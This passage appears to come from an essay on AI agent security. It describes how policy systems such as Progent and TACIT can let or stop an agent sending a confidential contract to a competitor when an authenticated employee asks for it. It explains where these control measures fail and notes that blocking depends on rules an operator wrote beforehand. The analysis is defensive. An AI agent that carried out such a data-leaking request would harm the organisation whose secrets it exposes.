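The user's request may itself be unacceptable. If an employee asks the agent to send a contract to a competitor, a faithful plan will include the email, and a policy that a language model derives from the request, as in Progent, may well allow it. Instruction integrity also holds, because an authenticated user gave the order. In Odersky and colleagues' TACIT, a wrapper kept secrets out of the agent's output even when the user asked for them, but this worked because an operator had classified the files beforehand. UT Austin's lecture likewise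 distinguishes whether a request is well formed from whether this particular agent may make it. To block the email, someone other than the employee must already have written a rule against sending the contract to competitors.
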